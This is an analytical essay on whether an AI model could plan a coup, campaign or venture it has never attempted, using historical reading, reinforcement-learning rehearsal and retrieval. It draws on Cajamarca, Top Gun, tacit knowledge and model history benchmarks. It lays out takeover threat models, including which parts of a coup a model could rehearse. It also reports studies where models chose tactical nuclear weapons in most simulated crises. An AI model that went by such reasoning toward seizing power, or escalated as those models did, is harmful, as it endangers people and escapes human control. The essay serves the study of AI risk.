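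A model's training data would also include many inaccurate versions of Cajamarca. Covey traces how the story changed. The earliest Spanish accounts presented Pizarro as a faithful servant of Christianity and of Charles V, although he had repeatedly broken the terms of his royal contract. By the 1600s, Spanish writers were treating his survival as a miracle. In the nineteenth century, Europeans and Americans with empires of their own cited the event as proof of Western superiority, and Covey thinks Diamond's bestseller perpetuated that myth. The lesson depends on the version. Someone who believes in a great battle will learn that a few well-armed men can beat an army, while someone who accepts Covey's account will learn that a victim who expects talks may arrive without his soldiers. If a model absorbed whichever version people had repeated most often, it might learn the wrong lesson.

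### Experience and circumstance

The Spaniards also had experience. According to TheCollector's *The Inca Empire*, Pizarro was 54 and had been fighting in the Americas for three decades. Hernando de Soto, who was with him, had already fought in Central America. But most of their companions had never been professional soldiers. *The Men of Cajamarca* (1972), James Lockhart's collection of biographies of those present, sorts them into groups that include minor nobles, clerks, businessmen, artisans and seamen. They were a fairly ordinary selection of the Spaniards who went on expeditions throughout the Americas. The leaders' experience may therefore have mattered more than the average man's.

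Pizarro could have got the idea of taking a hostage from the ballads, but he couldn't have learned from them how to keep frightened men hidden for a whole day or when to give the signal. That judgement more likely came from his years of campaigning. Even so, his experience didn't make the ambush safe. Covey calls its success unlikely, and the men seem to have thought so too, since some of them wet themselves.

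Much of the Spaniards' advantage came from circumstances they had done little to create. Atahuallpa had been fighting his brother Huascar, whom the nobility in the capital, Cuzco, recognised as the rightful ruler. His commanders had just captured Huascar, but the war had divided the empire and gave the Spaniards a reason to offer themselves as allies. Disease had probably helped cause the war. Many historians think smallpox reached the Andes before the Spaniards did and killed the previous emperor, Huayna Capac, leaving his sons to fight over the succession. The Spaniards also had steel weapons, guns and horses. The Incas had never faced a cavalry charge, and later Inca forces fought better in the open once they were used to horses.

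Atahuallpa was also experienced. He had governed a frontier province and was winning a civil war, and his dynasty had built its empire through both force and diplomacy. By Inca convention, the visitors had become his subjects when they received his beer. When he found them hiding, he ordered them out, as he could any subject. His experience seems to have misled him, because it came entirely from dealing with people who shared his conventions. This is the best evidence in the case for wide reading, because someone who had heard many stories of strangers seizing kings during negotiations might have brought the army.

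We can't tell from one battle how much each of these advantages contributed, because the same 168 men had the ballads, the news from Mexico, the experienced leaders and the horses. Cajamarca is also famous because it succeeded. To judge how much the stories helped, we would have to count the lesser-known expeditions whose leaders knew the same stories and failed. The case does show that an illiterate man with long experience could make good use of other people's experience. But nobody there was in the model's position, which is like that of a well-read scholar put in charge of the ambush without ever having left his university.

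### Whether intelligence can replace experience

Some people who think an AI could take over the world cite the conquistadors to argue that it might need only a modest advantage. They point out that Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured major ports around the Indian Ocean, all came from the same small part of Europe within a few decades, which makes it hard to explain their success by individual genius or luck. Better weapons don't seem to be enough to explain it either. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico, although they knew the country far better than he did.

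On this argument, the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy. The conquistadors seemed to know whom they could recruit as allies and when they could get away with breaking their word. They had this skill because they or their countrymen had done similar things before. The Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro had the example of Cortés. An AI would presumably have no experience of taking over the world, but greater intelligence might give it the benefits that experience gave the conquistadors.

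Other people objected that disease was mainly responsible for the conquests in the Americas, because it had wrecked the societies that the Spaniards attacked. Defenders of the argument replied that disease didn't help Albuquerque, and that it helped the other two mainly by causing disorder, which an AI might also be able to exploit. This reply is reasonable, but it would make the conquests evidence of what a small force can do against a society in turmoil, and weaker evidence of what it can do against a stable one.

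The step from experience to intelligence is harder to support. The 500 warriors are a thought experiment, and even if they would have failed, inexperience might not have been the reason. Neighbouring cities, for example, might have followed a foreigner but not a local rival. More importantly, none of the conquistadors had intelligence without experience, so their victories can't show that intelligence can replace experience. We would need studies of people who learn by reading, and tests of models themselves, to show that a model can work out from written accounts what Pizarro learned in thirty years of fighting.

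Unlike the Incas, Japan kept its independence when it faced Western powers with much better weapons in the 1850s, and it went on to modernise its economy and army. One explanation is that the Westerners had no great advantage over the Japanese in political experience. The Japanese government had also learned from another country's misfortune, as Polybius advised. After Dutch and Chinese traders at Nagasaki brought reports of Britain's victory over China in the Opium War, it withdrew a standing order to drive foreign ships away by force in 1842. But the officials who made that decision also had years of practical experience in government to help them judge what the reports meant.

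## The case that the model can practise before it acts

A third view holds that practice doesn't require the real event. An airline pilot can land with a failed engine fifty times in a simulator before an engine ever fails in flight. When one does, the pilot is a first-timer in the strict sense, but most passengers would still want that pilot to land the plane. The first two views leave out this kind of practice, because they assume that someone who has never been in a battle or a coup has had no practice at it. On the third view, a model doesn't have to be either a novice or a veteran, and its readiness for a new situation depends on how well it can rehearse.

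### Top Gun

The best-known evidence for rehearsal comes from American fighter pilots in the Vietnam War. According to Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*, the US Air Force shot down 4.7 enemy aircraft for each one it lost early in the Korean War, and 13.9 later in that war. Over North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, American pilots shot down 118 Soviet-built MiG fighters and lost 55 aircraft, or only about two shot down for each one lost. Before the war, Air Force pilots flew more than 100 ground-attack missions in each six-month training period but only six air-to-air missions, and they practised against aircraft like their own.

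In 1968 the Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why its pilots were doing so badly. His report dealt mostly with missiles, but it also recommended a school for air combat. The Navy Fighter Weapons School, or Top Gun, took its first class in March 1969. Its students fought mock battles against experienced combat pilots, who flew aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance.

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968, so we can compare the fighting before and after the pause. In the last 13 months before the pause, Navy pilots shot down nine MiGs and lost six aircraft. Between January 1972 and January 1973, the Navy's F-4 squadrons shot down 24 and lost two, or 12 to 1. The Air Force, which had put its effort into better equipment, shot down 48 and lost 24, or 2 to 1.

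*TOPGUN Turns 50*, a fact sheet from CNA, a research organisation that has long supported the school, credits the school's graduates and their students with helping to raise the ratio. Angevine thinks training made the main difference. After the war, Air Force crews named training as the chief reason for the Navy's success, and Navy pilots reported that fighting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good."

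However, the Navy also had better missiles by 1972. Its newest heat-seeking Sidewinder scored 23 kills in 50 firings, while the Air Force's version scored four in 31. The Navy used Sidewinders for 23 of its 24 kills, while the Air Force kept relying on the radar-guided Sparrow. Top Gun instructors told students to avoid the Sparrow because it was unreliable. This advice was descriptive knowledge, which a pilot could have got from a memo.

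The two services also managed their pilots differently. The Air Force sent crews home after a year or 100 missions and replaced them with less experienced ones. Its average fighter pilot had more than 500 hours in his type of aircraft when the air war began, but 240 by June 1968. The Navy kept sending the same pilots back, so many of them had combat experience as well as rehearsal.

William Sayers, a former military analyst writing for HistoryNet, disputes the usual story and argues that the Air Force's problem was a lack of radar warning. Its bombers mostly flew in over land from Thailand, where MiGs could get behind them unseen. The Navy attacked from the sea, with radar ships guarding its approach. The crews of 81% of the American aircraft lost in combat noticed the attack too late or not at all. In August 1972 the Air Force opened a control centre, called Teaball, that warned pilots about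 approaching MiGs. From then on, its dedicated fighter patrols shot down 15 MiGs and lost one aircraft, although the Air Force had no Top Gun.

Sayers also points out how small the Navy's numbers were. Eight of its kills came on a single day, 10 May 1972, and after that day it shot down 11 MiGs and lost three aircraft. (The 12 to 1 figure counts only the F-4 squadrons.)

Radar warning is a good explanation of why the Navy did better than the Air Force, but a weaker one of why the Navy improved, because the Navy already attacked from the sea in 1968 and had upgraded its ships' radar in early 1967. Better missiles, continued combat experience and luck may account for much of the improvement. The Navy's record gives some reason to believe that rehearsal works, but we can't infer how well it works from the 12 to 1 ratio.

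### The first ten missions

The Air Force eventually adopted rehearsal too. After the war, a group of its officers read studies suggesting that most combat losses happened during a pilot's first ten missions. According to Kleinholz's *40 years of Red Flag at Nellis*, they proposed an exercise, Red Flag, to give crews those ten missions over the Nevada desert. The first exercise took place in late 1975. Crews fought trained opponents in different aircraft and faced simulated missiles and guns from the ground. Afterwards they reviewed what had happened, at first on a chalkboard and later with recordings that showed each aircraft's position to within feet.

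*Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning* (Millikam and Frick, 1970), a preliminary Air Force study, discusses data on German, French and American pilots from the world wars. A pilot's chance of dying in a fight that ended with one side shot down fell steeply over the first few such fights, and levelled off at around 2% after about ten. This seems to show that pilots learn quickly if they survive, but the study also describes another possibility, that the worst pilots die first.

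This could happen even if no pilot learned anything. Suppose that half of a hundred pilots have a 30% chance of dying in each fight and the other half have a 2% chance. In the first fight, the average risk is 16%. By the eleventh, nearly all the weak pilots are dead, and the average risk among the survivors is about 3%. If that were the whole explanation, ten rehearsed missions would save lives only by showing the Air Force which pilots to ground.

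Millikam and Frick suspected that both learning and selection were at work, but called the evidence inconclusive. They thought settling the question might require simulation, because improvement could be measured only in pilots who survived.

Later wars offer some support for learning. *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence* (Watts, 2008) argues that, starting with the 1991 war against Iraq, realistic training ended a long American habit of doing badly in first battles. But American forces also had much better weapons than the Iraqis, so this evidence too is only suggestive.

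### How a model rehearses

A model can practise through reinforcement learning if someone builds it a practice environment. Suppose developers want a model to improve at persuading suppliers to deliver goods on credit. They have a second model play a supplier, with its own costs, worries and past experience of customers who didn't pay. A grader gives each conversation a 1 if the supplier agrees to reasonable terms and a 0 otherwise.

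The model has eight conversations with the same supplier, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. If three succeed, the average score is 3/8, or 0.375. In one common method, the training procedure subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.625 for a success and −0.375 for a failure. These figures determine how strongly it shifts the weights towards or away from what the model said in each conversation. The change in the weights is proportional to the sum of A × ∇log *p* over the eight conversations, where A is the score minus the average, *p* is the probability that the model gave to the words it used, and ∇log *p* is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability. The procedure repeats this many thousands of times with other suppliers.

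If all eight conversations fail, every score equals the average, A is zero and the model learns nothing. So a model can't learn to stage a coup by repeatedly failing at a simulated one, and would have to start with parts that it sometimes gets right. The procedure also rewards everything the model said in a successful conversation, including any clumsy remark that almost ruined it. Clumsy remarks become less likely only because, over many conversations, they turn up more often in failures. The longer each attempt lasts before anyone scores it, the more attempts the model usually needs to unlearn them.

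A model can make those attempts much faster than a person could. Ten thousand half-hour conversations would take a person about two and a half years of full-time work, but developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. They can then combine the corrections from all the copies into one set of weights, which every copy uses. Pilots can't pool their experience like this. By mid-1972 Top Gun had trained just over 200 naval aviators, who went back to their squadrons and taught the others, but each of those others still had to practise for himself.

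Practice helped AlphaStar reach the top league of *StarCraft II*, but it practised on the actual game. If copies of a model practise with a simulated supplier and pool what they learn, every copy also picks up the simulation's mistakes.

### When practice produces skill

Practice doesn't always make people better. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, known for studying experts who decide well under pressure, disagreed less than they had expected about when to trust an experienced person's judgement. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those signs.

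The environment can still be uncertain. Poker and warfare both involve luck, but good moves reliably improve the chances of winning. Long-term political outcomes and the future prices of individual shares are close to unpredictable, so practice at forecasting them mainly makes the forecaster more confident.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, where it is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is a doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he was predicting. Every case seemed to confirm his skill. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

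A simulation always satisfies half of these conditions, because it can score any attempt within minutes and follows the rules its designers gave it. But it may be a kind environment standing in for a wicked one. A model could practise political forecasting in a simulated country where garrisons respond predictably to threats, and become excellent at it, without learning anything about real garrisons. So the conditions must also hold for the real activity, or at least somebody must have enough real results to check the simulation against.

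Judged this way, each undertaking contains some parts that suit rehearsal and others that don't.

| Undertaking | Parts that suit rehearsal | Parts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | Timing movements, drafting announcements, keeping communications working | Judging which officers will change sides, or whether the public will accept a new government |
| Military campaign | Air combat, gunnery, moving supplies | Choosing aims, judging when the enemy will give up |
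| Business venture | Writing software, testing advertisements, routine bargaining | Choosing a market years ahead, merging with another company |

A military campaign has the most parts that suit rehearsal, because armies fight many small engagements and can reproduce them in training. Watts distinguishes tactics, which a trained person can often handle by recognising a familiar pattern, from the design of whole operations, which takes slow reasoning about problems with no definite solution. He cites a US military assessment of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which found that realistic training had given American forces an overwhelming advantage in fighting, but that critical operational skills were essentially untrained.

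Much of the daily work in a venture gives feedback within hours, and a model could practise some of it on real customers. Large decisions offer fewer chances to practise. *Expertise*, a teaching text on decision-making, raises the question of how many mergers with clear results a manager will see in a career.

A coup is the hardest case to practise, because its success depends so heavily on the parts that don't suit rehearsal. Plotters can rehearse the drive to the radio station, but they can't approach the garrison commander again and again to learn what persuades him. Some of the skill might still carry over from ordinary persuasion, which a model can practise with very large numbers of people. It is unclear how much would carry over, since people rarely risk execution by agreeing to an ordinary request.

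### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have already put models into simulated crises, though to observe them rather than to train them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its own move and then chose its actual one. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes made a nuclear-level move more extreme than the model had chosen.

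Claude won eight of its twelve games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. Deadlines changed the order. Claude won all six of these games that had no deadline, but only two of the six that had one. GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, after becoming far more willing to escalate. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

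Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved. Its opponents failed to adjust, even though they could see its earlier moves. This result counts against the idea that a model can learn what it needs during a single attempt. It is weak evidence about practice through reinforcement learning, because nobody trained the models on these games.

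The win rates mostly measure style, because the rules favoured whoever escalated further. A leader who won a disputed region by using nuclear weapons there still counted as the winner. The forecasts come closer to measuring skill, because a forecast is right or wrong whatever the forecaster's temperament. Payne gave each option a hidden value, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But the models were predicting other models, and no people played the same games for comparison.

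*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) did compare models with people, using four exercises that instructors had written for graduate students at American universities. The exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. All but the wildfire exercise had a second round. Six models received the same background material and lists.

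In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each list had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a situation becomes more complicated. A simpler possible explanation is that the models didn't have the first round's results. The students heard and discussed those results before they chose again, while the prompt asked the models for both rounds in a single answer.

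The paper accepts that even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown skill, because nobody established that the students chose well. The students also weren't experienced diplomats. The study does measure the models' style. They most often justified their choices by the need for stability and de-escalation, and rarely argued from the balance of power.

That is hard to reconcile with models using nuclear weapons in nearly every game, especially since GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The most likely reason is that the exercises had different rules. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the effect of rules directly in 320 simple games, in which models repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. With two players who didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. Adding a third player raised this to 81%, and telling two players that the game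 would last exactly ten rounds raised it to 100%. Letting two players exchange messages lowered it to 42.5%. A designer who left out the messages would therefore create a much more warlike opponent, perhaps unintentionally, and a model trained against it could learn to strike first.

### Opponents that surprise their designers

The main objection to the third view is that a real opponent, unlike a simulated one, doesn't have to behave as the simulation's designers expect. Before the Vietnam War, for example, tests predicted that the Sparrow missile would hit its target 71% of the time. In combat there between 1965 and 1968, fewer than 9% of those fired brought down an aircraft. The testers had used carefully stored missiles against drones that flew high and didn't manoeuvre, and had blamed failures on poor maintenance or faulty test procedure. American planners had expected to shoot at slow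 Soviet bombers.

Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse, because it strengthens whatever earns a high score. If the simulated supplier agrees whenever a customer mentions a rival's prices, the model will learn to mention them constantly, and real suppliers may end the conversation.

The best reply is that designers can give the opponent its own aims and let it try to win, rather than deciding how it behaves. Top Gun's instructors played this kind of opponent and made the practice harder than the real fights. War on the Rocks' *Decline of Operational Art* (2025) recommends playing strategic wargames against human opponents, because planners may not otherwise realise how much of their craft they have lost. Developers could train a model against people, or against another model that learns from its own defeats. An opponent that keeps learning would eventually stop falling for the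 trick about rival prices. Developers could also vary the simulation enough that no single trick works everywhere.

This reply is strong when the people who design the practice know the real opponent. Top Gun's instructors had fought in Vietnam, and a company can compare its simulated suppliers with real ones and correct the simulation. The reply is much weaker for a coup, because people who understand the garrison are hard to find and can't play the opponent ten thousand times. A second model can, but it learned about garrisons from much the same books, so ten thousand rehearsals might not expose a mistake that both models share.

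## What written history leaves out and what a model retains

Nearly everything a model knows about coups comes from what people have written, whether it reads about them or practises against another model. The writers may have left out what someone attempting a coup would need to know, or the model may be unable to recall it when it matters.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, gave the best-known reason to expect gaps in the record. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a friend in a crowd without being able to say how, and they ride bicycles without knowing what keeps them upright. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the curve stops the fall. If the bicycle leans at angle θ and moves at speed *v*, the curve that balances it has radius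 *r* = *v*²/(*g* tan θ), where *g* is gravitational acceleration. At half the speed, the rider must turn four times as sharply for the same lean. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner from falling off.

Polanyi thought people attend to one thing by relying on other things they don't attend to. A carpenter watches the nail and relies on the feel of the hammer in her palm. If she later writes about the job, she will describe the nail. Polanyi's idea overlaps with Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing facts, but it also explains why even an honest, careful author would leave things out.

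The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credits Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. He lists fields where researchers have found that such knowledge matters, including nuclear weapons, biological procedures, veterinary surgery and laser-building, which he studied himself.

### A laser that nobody built from written sources

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which physicists soon called the TEA laser. No other laboratory had got much beyond half that pressure. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

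Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and much had been published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had brought in someone who knew how to build one. Visitors often had to go back or call with more questions. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

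Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that scientists publish enough to show they have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which protected their secrets because the visitors didn't know what to ask.

Often, though, the builders didn't know what made their lasers work. One said he had four theories that contradicted each other. At one laboratory, success depended on a transformer's inductance, which people then thought was insignificant. A Canadian scientist noticed its importance only because he had built such lasers before.

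Instructions could also mislead. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found the machining impossible. Another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

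The study covers only a dozen laboratories, and Collins accepted that someone might in principle reinvent the laser without reading anything. Still, it is some evidence against the view that reading can replace experience, because these readers were trained physicists with their own laboratories.

However, much of what they learned from each other was not tacit in Polanyi's strict sense. For example, Collins wrote down that banister rail will do, so a model can now read it. By 1974 one journal article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that wanted to follow it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result. Written instructions can evidently improve as authors find out what readers need, provided someone wants to help the reader.

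In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compared science to learning a language or a culture rather than to passing on separate bits of information. Language models complicate this comparison because they learned language from text. English speakers say "a big red barn" and not "a red big barn". Few could state the rule, but a model picks it up from the many sentences that follow it. So a model can acquire some tacit knowledge if that knowledge leaves a pattern in what people write. A cyclist's balance corrections and a plotter's feeling that a colonel agreed too quickly leave almost no such pattern.

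The same reply applies to part of Collins's later work. According to Taber's (2013) review, Collins argues that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society, and that machines can't perform actions that depend on interpreting social context. A model may have absorbed a good deal of this knowledge from what societies write, but much less of the knowledge of groups that write little down.

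### What accounts of coups and campaigns leave out

Conspirators write very little down, because a letter can get them hanged. Historians therefore typically report in a sentence that the plotters won over the commander of a regiment, and rarely explain how the plotters decided he was safe to approach. That decision may have taken months of remarks that either man could later deny, and even the plotter who was best at judging such things might not have been able to explain how he did it.

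Historians also learn little about plans that people dropped. In September 1938 a group of German officers and officials planned to overthrow Hitler if he went to war over Czechoslovakia. The Munich agreement averted that war, and they gave up the plan. Most of what historians know about it comes from members of the group who described it later, when they had good reason to exaggerate their opposition to Hitler.

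Claus von Stauffenberg took a bomb to meetings with Hitler at least twice in the weeks before 20 July 1944 and left without setting it off. On one of those days his allies in Berlin had already put troops on alert and had to pass it off as an exercise. These details survive largely because the attempt on 20 July failed and the Gestapo interrogated everyone it could find. Nobody knows how many other conspirators abandoned their plans unnoticed. A reader therefore sees mostly the occasions when people went ahead, and seldom learns how experienced people recognised that they should stop.

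Accounts of campaigns are fuller, because armies give orders in writing. But an order records the plan the general chose, and usually leaves out the plans he rejected and how close he came to choosing them. Before the Normandy landings, Dwight Eisenhower wrote a short note taking the blame, to be used if they failed. He told the aide who kept it that he had written similar notes before earlier landings and torn them up.

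Doubts like Eisenhower's are easy to forget once everyone knows the result. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told different groups different endings, and told one group no ending. People who had heard an ending judged it to have been more likely all along, even when it was false, and thought the facts pointing towards it were more relevant.

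Historians also know how the events they describe ended, so one writing about a failed coup may mention the colonel's "fatal delay", and a model can learn that fatal delays come before failures. On the night of the coup, nobody can tell the colonel whether his delay is fatal or prudent. Letters, diaries and newspapers written before the outcome partly correct this, and a model's training data includes many of them. People also record successes more often than failures, so readers see fewer of the plans that looked equally good but failed.

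### Texts that record how people did it

Some writers do set out to describe procedure, as Edward Luttwak did in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968). He compared the book to a cookery book and arranged it around the problems that plotters face rather than coup by coup. Unlike histories, it gives a model a comparison of many cases by someone looking for what they have in common. But Luttwak was in his twenties and generalising mainly from other people's coups, so his book is better evidence that a reader can extract a method from the record than that a first-timer could carry out that method.

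Memoirs are better on motives and rejected options because their authors were there, but people also write them to defend themselves. After the Second World War, German generals such as Erich von Manstein blamed Hitler for defeats and played down their own mistakes, and many readers believed them for decades.

Court records are less flattering, since opposing lawyers can challenge a witness about who telephoned whom and when. They come mostly from failed coups, because plotters who win don't put themselves on trial, so the records fill some of the gaps in other accounts. But a prosecutor is trying to prove guilt, and the verdict doesn't depend on whether the plot would have worked with a different commander.

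In a military after-action review, soldiers compare what they meant to do with what happened and discuss what to change. They usually do this within hours, which leaves much less room for hindsight. But many reviews are spoken or secret, and most concern exercises or small actions rather than the design of a campaign.

Businesses leave the most ordinary paperwork. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, a US regulator published roughly half a million of its employees' emails, and AI developers have used them as training data. The emails show people at work before they knew how things would turn out. No comparable collection exists for a coup, so the record is probably less adequate for coups than for the other undertakings.

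### Tests of what models know about history

A model may also retain only part of what it has read. *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models using Seshat, a databank covering 600 past societies. The models had to say, for example, whether a society had writing in a certain period, choosing from "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The two "inferred" answers meant that scholars had only indirect evidence.

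Scores ranged from 33.6% for a small Llama model to 46.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 25% for guessing. Each score is the average of a model's success rates on the four kinds of answer, so a model couldn't do well by always choosing "present", which was right 47% of the time. The best score on warfare was 45.5%. When the researchers counted only the plain "present" and "absent" questions, the best overall score was 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

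GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8% on a high-school world history test, so the Seshat questions revealed gaps that easier ones had missed. But Hauser and colleagues didn't test any historians. Most of their questions also concerned societies before about 1850, so the results provide little evidence about modern coups.

Scores on other history tests vary just as much. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five of them and found that performance collapsed when the questions were absent from the training data, covered non-Western history or required a written answer. He concluded that the leading models could not reason historically. Since he submitted the paper in November 2025, models have become much better, at least at recalling facts.

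*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 difficult questions in fields including law, business and the humanities, without letting them search. The best accuracy was 39%. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), from the same organisation, dropped questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.1 still answered 68% correctly.

Models have also become better at indicating when they lack an answer. In 2025, when GPT-5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining or answering partially. The lowest rate in the new version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. This matters when a model has to act, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the missing information.

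Expert-level history is still difficult for models. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, had historians write 400 questions about China's imperial civil service examinations, with about 27 marking criteria for each. The best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100 on the questions about terms, facts and reasoning. The models were worst at bringing together conflicting views, and even the best met fewer than a quarter of the criteria for this.

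About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. The leading models were competitive with them on historical reasoning, but on definitions and facts the models fell far behind historians who could consult books. The low marks are therefore partly due to the test being very hard.

Models also had trouble with conflicting accounts in a simpler test. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 rarely mentioned facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave at least one of the documented answers almost every time, but gave both only 52.4% of the time. Models tended to leave out the version that appeared in fewer documents. They could do the same with competing accounts of an event like Cajamarca, which would matter more to a plotter than a birth date.

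### Forgetting and never having been told

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model never stored a fact or stored it but couldn't recall it. To separate the two, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied it, either by continuing the text or by answering a direct question placed after the passage. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and from both directions. For example, they might ask where Oasis played its first show, and also which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

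GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. They had the most trouble with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, nearly as many as from the most popular ones, but it could recall only 63% of those it had stored, compared with 85% for popular pages. When such models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed.

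GPT-5 also recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text but 74% when it was reversed, though reasoning first nearly closed the gap. Someone in the middle of a coup faces something like the reversed question, because they start with a silent garrison and need to remember where that has happened before, rather than starting with the name of an old coup and asking what went wrong. A model might therefore have stored a useful precedent and still fail to retrieve it, although Calderon and colleagues tested single facts and not whole situations.

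Search tools can repair some of these gaps.

| Why the model lacks the knowledge | Example | Whether search helps |
|---|---|---|
| It stored the fact but can't recall it | A little-known coup that failed for the same reason | Yes, if the model realises it should look |
| The fact is in writing but the model never read it | A government file released last month | Yes, if the file is online |
| People know it but haven't written it down | Which officer the soldiers really obey | No, but the model could ask someone |
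| Nobody can put it into words | How a plotter senses that a colonel is lying | No |

Even in the first two cases, search helps only if the model uses it well. According to *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a model has to recognise when it needs outside information, write a good query and use the results properly. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs background knowledge to search efficiently, for example to understand an acronym.

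Retrieval also depends on having good sources to retrieve. When Gao and colleagues gave models documents retrieved from a collection, the seven commercial models averaged 20.2 out of 100, compared with 23.8 when the prompt simply asked for professional work. Retrieval scored lower because the collections contained few good sources on the subject and the extracts were often a distraction. Supplying the right documents directly can work better. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) described a historian who was getting good results by giving models original sources to work on, which doesn't depend on what the models can recall.

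A model could ask people for knowledge they haven't written down, as the laser physicists did. The physicists got useful answers mainly from one government laboratory, which was so far ahead of the universities that it risked little by helping them. Asking is less likely to work with an officer who knows whether his regiment would join a coup, because he has a great deal to lose by answering.

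## How far reading replaces practice in people

Even a complete written record would help a model only if knowing what others did can replace doing it. Researchers have often found that surgeons, rocket builders and shopkeepers benefit from other people's experience. But nearly all these learners had practised their trade before anyone measured what they learned, so the findings may not apply to a learner that has only read.

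### Two ways reading could help

Economists call two things substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, and complements if having one makes the other more useful. A bus pass is a substitute for a bicycle, and a bicycle pump is a complement. Reading and practice could be either. Suppose we sort people into four groups by whether they have read about a task and whether they have practised it, and 100 people from each group attempt it. The table shows how many succeed in each group, using invented numbers.

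| | Neither | Reading only | Practice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading is a substitute for practice | 10 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Reading is a complement to practice | 10 | 12 | 50 | 60 |

If reading is a substitute for practice, it adds 30 successes per hundred attempts among people without practice but only 10 among people with it. If reading is a complement, it adds 2 among people without practice and 10 among people with it. A researcher who tested only experienced people would see successes rise from 50 to 60 either way and would rightly conclude that reading helps them, but couldn't tell whether someone who had only read would succeed 40 times in a hundred or 12. To find out, the researcher would need to test people without practice, or at least people whose practice varied enough to show whether it made reading more useful.

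### Heart surgeons

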